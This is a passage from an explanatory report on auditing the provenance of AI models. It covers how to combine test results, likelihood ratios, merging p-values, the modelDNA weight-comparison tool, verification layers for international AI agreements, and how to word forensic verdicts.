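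Few organisations could afford to train 299 large models. A practical trial would use many small models and a few large ones, so its results would be less certain for the large commercial models that most disputes concern. The organisers could also slip known models into an auditor's routine work, as WADA does with drug samples, in case auditors take more care when they know they are being tested.

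### Secret standards and the right to check them

A developer accused on the basis of secret questions can't check whether the questions were suitable or whether the control models resembled its own, just as a beekeeper whose honey fails a test against a closed database can't check the data.

Secrecy also lets the auditor cheat or fool itself. If an auditor tries 20 independent question sets, each with a 1% false positive rate, and reports only the most incriminating result, it has about an 18% chance of accusing an innocent developer. The auditor should therefore commit to its choices too, by publishing a hash of the questions, the control models and the cut-off before the test.

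The ownership scheme Chain & Hash uses a similar safeguard. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes it as using a cryptographic hash to assign each of ten private queries an answer from a list of 256, so the owner can't simply choose the answers after seeing a suspected model's responses. The scheme requires at least two matches, which an unrelated model would produce about once in 1,500 tests if its answers were random picks from the list.

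Three remedies let the accused developer check a secret standard without making it public straight away:

- **Sealed disclosure.** An independent expert acting for the developer sees the questions, the answers and the control scores under a duty of confidentiality. The expert can repeat the calculation and object to unsuitable controls. But the expert can't discuss the questions with the developer's engineers, who know the model best, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely.
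- **A second laboratory.** Another laboratory tests the same committed file with its own questions and controls. This costs about as much as the original test. It can also repeat the original mistake if both laboratories chose their controls from the same few public models.
- **Release after use.** Once the case is over, the auditor publishes everything and anyone can check it against the hash. The auditor then needs new questions for the next case.

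Releasing the test questions works best for models with public weights, because weights published before the questions can't have been adjusted to them, and outsiders can repeat the test exactly. A hosted model may have changed by the time the questions are released, so the auditor should keep its original answers, preferably signed by the developer's service when it sent them. Neither side can then dispute what the model said.

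Secret evidence is enough for deciding which models to examine more closely. Before a regulator imposes a fine, however, the developer should get at least sealed disclosure of the evidence or a test by a second laboratory, because publishing the evidence after the case is too late to prevent a wrong decision.

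## Combining the results into one verdict

The tests in an audit may give conflicting results, but the people who commissioned it want one answer. The auditor should choose the rule for combining results before testing starts, because an auditor who has already seen the results could pick a rule that gives the answer somebody wants.

### One match, or all of them

Suppose an auditor runs three tests for the same thing. Each has a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, and their errors are independent.

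| Rule for reporting a match | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test matches | 1 − 0.99³, about 3% | 99.9% |
| At least two match | 0.03% | 97% |
| All three match | 0.01³, or one in a million | 0.9³, about 73% |

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same rules in medicine, where accepting any one match is called "believe the positive" and requiring two tests to agree is called "believe the negative". With three equally good tests, requiring a match on at least two is usually a sensible compromise.

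The figures depend heavily on the tests erring independently. If the three tests always erred together, every rule would give 1% and 90%, the same as a single test. An auditor who required all three tests to agree, in order to avoid a false accusation, would then have a false positive rate of one in a hundred while believing it was one in a million.

Requiring every test to agree is also a bad rule when the tests detect different things. Comparing weights can't detect distillation, so an auditor who required a weight match before reporting distillation would clear every student model trained from scratch. When a claim combines several statements, as "trained only on licensed data" does, the auditor needs a separate finding for each statement and should combine tests only when they address the same one.

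### One suspect and many candidate parents

An auditor who doesn't know which model a suspect might descend from has to compare it with a list. modelDNA, the weight-comparison tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, has 37 base models in its reference database. If each comparison had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 31%

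The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 37 candidates, a cut-off of 1%/37, or about 0.027%, for each one keeps the total error at or below 1%, however the errors are related. If scores follow a bell curve and descent raises them by four standard deviations, the stricter cut-off lowers the sensitivity from 95% to about 71%. An accuser who names one parent in advance makes only one comparison, so can keep the 1% cut-off and avoid that loss.

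*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's on the same prompts, then tests whether all the candidates are equally far away. It shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times to estimate what chance alone would produce. If the nearest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the procedure moves it into the set of possible parents and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when the test no longer detects a difference among the remaining candidates.

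The researchers tested this on 455 public models with up to 3 billion weights. When a list of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and held 2.1 models on average. But the guarantee only limits how often the set misses a true ancestor. The proof that the set also excludes all other models relies on every true ancestor being closer to the suspect than every unrelated model. That assumption fails for the two separately trained Pythia models, which agreed with each other more than one of them agreed with its own descendant. The paper reasonably presents such tools as a first screen before more demanding checks.

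### A worked audit of "trained from scratch"

A rule that counts matches treats a strong test and a weak one alike. The ratio used earlier to weigh a single positive result avoids this. It is called a likelihood ratio, and it works for any result or combination of results:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the model is derived / probability of the result if it is not

Suppose a developer says it trained a model from scratch, and a competitor says the model descends from its own model P. From what is already known about the case, the auditor puts the odds of descent at 1:9, a probability of 10%. The weight test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 95. The output test has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, which gives 17. (All these figures are invented.) Both tests match. If their errors are independent,

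odds of descent = 1/9 × 95 × 17 ≈ 179

and the probability of descent is 99.4%.

If the output test only repeats what the weight test has already shown, the auditor should leave out the factor of 17. The odds are then 95:9, which is a 91% probability that the developer is not telling the truth. The chance that the developer is telling the truth rises from about one in 180 to about one in 12, even though the test results are the same.

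Most real cases will lie between these two. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formula for tests that are partly dependent. Applied to this audit, it gives

probability of two matches if derived = 0.95 × 0.85 + c₁

probability of two matches if not derived = 0.01 × 0.05 + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ measure how much more often the tests agree than independence would predict. With positive dependence, c₁ can be at most 0.0425 here and c₂ at most 0.0095. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint of the range to represent moderate dependence. That gives a likelihood ratio of 158 and a probability of 94.6%. Almost all of the change comes from c₂, which raises the rate of double false matches from 5 in 10,000 to about 52.

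Auditors rarely know how often two tests both falsely match the same model, because most studies of AI provenance test one method at a time. Medicine has the same problem. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers typically don't report dependence between tests. To measure the rate of double false matches, an auditor has to run both tests on the same models of known origin. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% requires testing 598 unrelated models and finding no double false matches. Without that evidence, it is safer to rely on the stronger test and treat the other as supporting evidence.

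Ordinary mistakes also limit how strongly a match can count as evidence. If one audit in 1,000 mixes up the files (another invented figure), and the mix-up produces a match, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000. This is another reason not to read tiny p-values as literal odds. Repeating the test on a fresh copy from a separate source would strengthen the case more than a smaller p-value would.

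### How possible evasion weakens a negative result

If neither test matches, the likelihood ratios are 0.05/0.99 (about 0.051) for the weight test and 0.15/0.95 (about 0.158) for the output test. If the errors are independent, the probability of descent falls from 10% to 0.09%, which seems to nearly rule out descent.

The sensitivities behind that figure come from models whose developers were not trying to hide anything. Suppose that 30% of developers who copy a model also alter it so that both tests fail. Then

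probability of no match if derived = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.305

An honest developer would get two negative results 94% of the time, so the combined likelihood ratio is about 0.32. The probability of descent is then 3.5%, nearly 40 times higher than before. More tests that fail against the same alteration would not lower this probability below about 3.2%, even if they caught every other copied model.

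The same assumption has almost no effect on a positive result. If both tests match, the probability of descent is still 99.2%, because evasion makes matches rarer without making false matches more common.

The auditor needs a test that the alteration does not affect, such as replaying the training record from its random starting weights. If that test catches 90% of copied models, altered or not, and wrongly flags 1% of honest records, passing it would lower the probability that the model was copied from 3.5% to about 0.4%. The 30% is a guess, and nobody has good data on how often developers try to evade these tests. An auditor can still calculate the result for several values and report which ones would change the verdict.

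### Merging p-values

Some tests give a p-value but no reliable estimate of their sensitivity, so the auditor can't calculate a likelihood ratio. If several p-values test the same null hypothesis, the auditor can merge them into one. Fisher's method, which Zhu and colleagues used to combine p-values from a model's layers, requires independent p-values. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes methods that remain valid however the p-values depend on each other.

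The table applies five methods to two invented sets of three p-values. K is the number of p-values.

| Method | Merged p-value | Condition | For 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | For 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | From −2 × Σ ln p, a chi-squared value with 2K degrees of freedom | Independence | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Bonferroni | K × the smallest | Any dependence | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Twice the mean | 2 × the ordinary average | Any dependence | 0.04 | 0.53 |
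| Geometric mean | 2.718 × the Kth root of the product | Any dependence | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.718 × ln K × K / Σ(1/p) | Any dependence, K above 2 | 0.06 | 0.009 |

Bonferroni works best when one test gives a very strong result and the rest show little. Twice the mean works better when all the tests give similar, moderately strong results, but a single large p-value can make the combined result non-significant. As with the decision rule, the auditor has to choose the method in advance.

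Fisher's method and the geometric mean both use the product of the p-values. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) describes Fisher's method as the geometric mean under the assumption of independence. Three p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.0007 with that assumption and 0.054 without it. Three tests on the same file with the same questions could easily have related errors, so an auditor who uses Fisher's method should explain why the errors are independent.

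The mean of the p-values has to be doubled because a plain average can overstate the evidence, as an example with two tests shows. Suppose that whenever test A gives a p-value p below 0.05, test B gives 0.05 − p, and that otherwise B gives the same value as A. Each test is valid on its own, but their average is exactly 0.025 whenever A is below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time by chance. A plain average of 0.025 should therefore be reported as 0.05. Vovk and Wang point out that no factor smaller than 2 is sufficient in general.

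Merging can't correct p-values that came from unsuitable comparison data. It also doesn't make sense to merge a p-value for descent with one for the use of a particular archive, because a small merged p-value would show only that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false, not which one.

### modelDNA as a working case

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples instead of the full 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. It compares four kinds of signal from the weights and combines their average similarities, s₁ to s₄, into a single score:

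score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄))

The score lies between 0 and 1. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ can't be negative, so greater similarity never lowers it.

When the tool can't calculate a signal, for example because the two models have different shapes, it fills in the average value for unrelated pairs. This favours the developer, because a neutral value would lie between the averages for related and unrelated pairs, although Bin Adil and Aamir say the substitution keeps a missing signal from counting as evidence in either direction. The choice is defensible in a tool meant above all to avoid false accusations, but it makes the tool less sensitive for models published in awkward formats.

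A score of 0.90 or more counts as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90 the tool abstains, calling the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Its eight possible verdicts are:

- exact copy
- quantised copy
- fine-tune
- same lineage, for a descendant with heavier further training
- likely merge, if the model matches bases from two different families
- same family, unresolved
- no match
- insufficient evidence.

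If two base models from the same family score within 0.03 of each other, modelDNA reports a tie. Some fine-tuned models match two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model equally well, so naming either version as the parent would be a guess.

The main test compared each of 15 public models, whose origins their publishers had documented, with eight candidate parents. Bin Adil and Aamir left two difficult cases out of the scoring. For the other 13, the tool ranked the correct parent first every time, and it reported no match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66. The 0.66 score falls inside the abstention band, although Bin Adil and Aamir describe the band as empty on these data.

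These results are encouraging but come from a small sample. With no errors in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, screening an unrelated model against all 37 bases would produce at least one false match about 65% of the time. The comparisons also reuse the same few models, so they amount to fewer than 107 independent tests. With 13 correct answers out of 13, the sensitivity could be as low as 79%.

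The two excluded cases show why the tool needs a good abstention rule. One was a quantised copy in a format the tool can't fully read. The tool abstained, although it ranked the true parent first on the signals it could calculate. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" with a note about the different number of layers. "Insufficient evidence" would have been the better verdict, because a reader who skips the note will think the tool has ruled out derivation, although the model is derived.

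A separate function estimates the recipe of a merged model. It looks for the fractions α, adding up to 1, that best reproduce the model's sampled weights y from those of its candidate parents:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The tool reports a merge only if a mixture of parents reduces the unexplained part by at least 30% compared with the best single parent, because adding an irrelevant relative can reduce it by about 25%. For Monarch-7B, the estimated fractions were within 0.011 of the published recipe, but the mixture reduced the unexplained part by only 22%, so the tool called the result ambiguous. That verdict was less informative than the estimated fractions, but with a lower threshold the tool would have wrongly reported ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

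Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the formula to artificial models, so a score of 0.94 does not mean a 94% chance of descent. They advise users to trust the ranking more than the exact number. The score also depends on how common related pairs were among those models, so an auditor shouldn't multiply it by separate prior odds. The four signals all come from one file, so they are not independent tests.

### Six layers for international agreements

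States that agree to limit AI development would want to check one another's compliance, and a state trying to cheat would have far more resources than a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
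|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Researchers have repeatedly broken similar features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with replay | Too imprecise to reveal small undeclared projects |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
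| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

Each layer, when fully built, is meant to cover the whole problem. It would check that declared models came from the declared process and have the required properties, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. The layers would therefore back one another up, whereas in many audits each test covers a different part of the claim and one failure leaves a gap.

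The layers can also protect each other. To defeat a chip's security features, a state would need people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or change the design, and any of them might reveal the effort. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but warn that automation could reduce these numbers.

The three layers that rely on people are probably not "largely independent". A state can weaken all three at once by confining the work to a few carefully watched loyalists. Suppose each layer would catch half of all violations (an invented figure). If their failures were independent, together they would catch 88%. If all three missed the same violations, together they would catch only half, the same as one layer alone. The technical layers have more varied weaknesses, although taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what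 they record.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence could start with relatively little preparation, while putting a sensor or tap on every chip might take millions of devices. The design is also too coarse for many disputes about training data. It could expose an undeclared training run that lasted months, but a developer can train on a pirated book in a few steps of a declared run.

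### Ordering tests by cost

An auditor with many models to check can't run the most expensive test on all of them. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, describes the usual solution in public health, which is to give everyone a sensitive test and then give those who test positive a more specific and perhaps more expensive one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 commercial models are derived from others. An output test costs $10, and a private weight test at the developer's office costs $1,000. With the error rates from the worked audit, independent errors and invented prices, the options are:

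| Plan | Weight tests needed | Derived models found | False matches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight test for every model | 1,000 | 95 | 9 | $1,000,000 |
| Output test first | 130 | 81 | Fewer than 1 | $140,000 |
| Output test first, with a looser cut-off (97% sensitivity, 20% false positives) | 277 | 92 | 2 | $287,000 |

Screening with the usual cut-off saves the most money but misses 19 derived models, mostly because the output test clears them and they aren't tested again. Fanshawe and colleagues describe this as the main danger of testing in sequence, since even a good second test can't catch models that the first test has already cleared. The looser cut-off catches most of the missed models for about double the cost. The auditor can accept more false matches at the screening stage because each one leads only to another test.

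Retesting the cleared models with a similar method would help less than it seems. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among cases the first missed.

The best order for the tests also depends on the auditor's access to the model. If the weights are public, a two-minute scan may take less work than thousands of queries. If the model is closed, the auditor has to start with its outputs and can cite any match as grounds for requesting the weights. To check a claim that certain data was excluded, the auditor should start with quick tests that could refute it, because one clear trace of that data makes a compute-heavy replay of the training unnecessary.

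The plan should also state when testing will stop. An auditor who keeps adding tests until one matches is using the any-one-match rule, even if they report using a different one.

### When results conflict

Suppose the output test in the worked audit matches but the weight test doesn't. The combined likelihood ratio is 0.86, which lowers the probability of descent only from 10% to 8.7%. Reporting only this figure would leave out the conflict between the tests, which helps narrow down what may have happened because different histories produce different combinations of results.

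| Results | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs match, weights do not | Distillation, shared training data or an altered copy | Provider's usage logs, early checkpoints, and weight tests that don't depend on the order of the units |
| Weights match, outputs do not | Heavy further training, or a different model behind the public service | Whether the service runs the file the auditor tested |
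| Direct weight comparison is low, singular values match | A harmless file conversion, deliberate reordering or a false match | The conversion software, and a test that pairs units by their activity |
| Training record passes replay, but a canary test is positive | Undeclared data in steps nobody replayed, or a marker that arrived through a supplier | Search the committed data for the marker, then replay more steps |

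modelDNA flags the combination in the third row as an anomaly. It can be innocent, since the program that converts many models to a common format for home computers reorders some of the attention weights. modelDNA reverses that change before it compares them.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspecting side first asks for clarification, then investigates the site or activity more closely. If doubt remains, it can demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could call for a pause in the work, and the parties could impose partial penalties to deter a state from committing many small, deniable violations.

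A commercial audit could use the early steps with little change. The developer might explain a weight match by producing a licence, or explain a canary match by naming the reseller that supplied the article. The auditor should record and check the explanation, and keep the original result in the report even if the explanation proves correct.

### Wording the verdict

Courts have long dealt with experts who claim more than their tests can show. In *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator asks expert witnesses in England and Wales to compare two mutually exclusive propositions and report how much more probable the findings are under one than the other. European forensic institutes, in a guideline quoted in a document from NIST, the American standards agency, likewise tell experts to assess the findings and not to give an opinion on which proposition is true.

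The right prior probability depends on evidence the auditor may not have seen, such as emails about copying. With a likelihood ratio of 95, a prior of 1% becomes a posterior of 49%, and a prior of 50% becomes 99%. The auditor can publish the likelihood ratio with a short table showing the posterior for each of several priors, and leave the choice of prior to the people deciding the case.

The guidance also limits how precisely an expert may state a ratio. If a ratio of 10 or more rests on a large, relevant set of data, the expert reports it to two significant figures. If the data are limited, the expert gives only the order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". When an expert combines methods, the result can be no more precise than the least precise method. Most AI provenance tests currently have limited data. Verbal scales can help readers, and SWGDAM, an American working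 group on DNA analysis, uses one with four levels of support: limited, moderate, strong and very strong. The Forensic Science Regulator warns against converting such words back into numbers.

For the worked audit, where nobody has measured how often the two tests err together, a careful verdict might read:

> We compared model P with the model file whose hash is given below. The file matched P on both the weight test and the output test. Using the weight test alone, we consider its result ten to one hundred times more probable if the file derives from P than if its weights began as random numbers. We have not assessed whether any copying was licensed.

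The last sentence separates what the tests address from what they don't. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes between where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether it was an offence. In a provenance dispute, the weights can show that two models have a common origin. Establishing who copied the file requires records or witnesses, and establishing whether they had permission requires the licence.

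Negative results need the same care. The guidance treats "I found none of the material" as a fact but warns that "None of the material was present" may not be one. The same difference applies to several common audit results:

| Result | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| No match with 37 base models | "We found no match with these models. The tests detect about 95% of ordinary derived models and cannot detect distillation." | "The developer trained the model from scratch." |
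| Positive test on a collection of articles | "The developer probably trained on a substantial part of this collection, or on close copies." | "The developer used every article." |
| Replay of 1% of steps, with no fault | "We are about 95% confident that fewer than 300 recorded steps are false." | "The developer used no other data." |
| Too few usable signals | "The evidence is insufficient for a finding." | "The model passed." |

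The Forensic Science Regulator also expects experts to say how widely other competent experts might differ, and to give a broad range when data are scarce or the assumptions are controversial. An auditor can test this by giving the raw results to a colleague who hasn't seen the first conclusion. If the colleague reaches a different verdict, the published report should include both and explain which assumption led to the difference.
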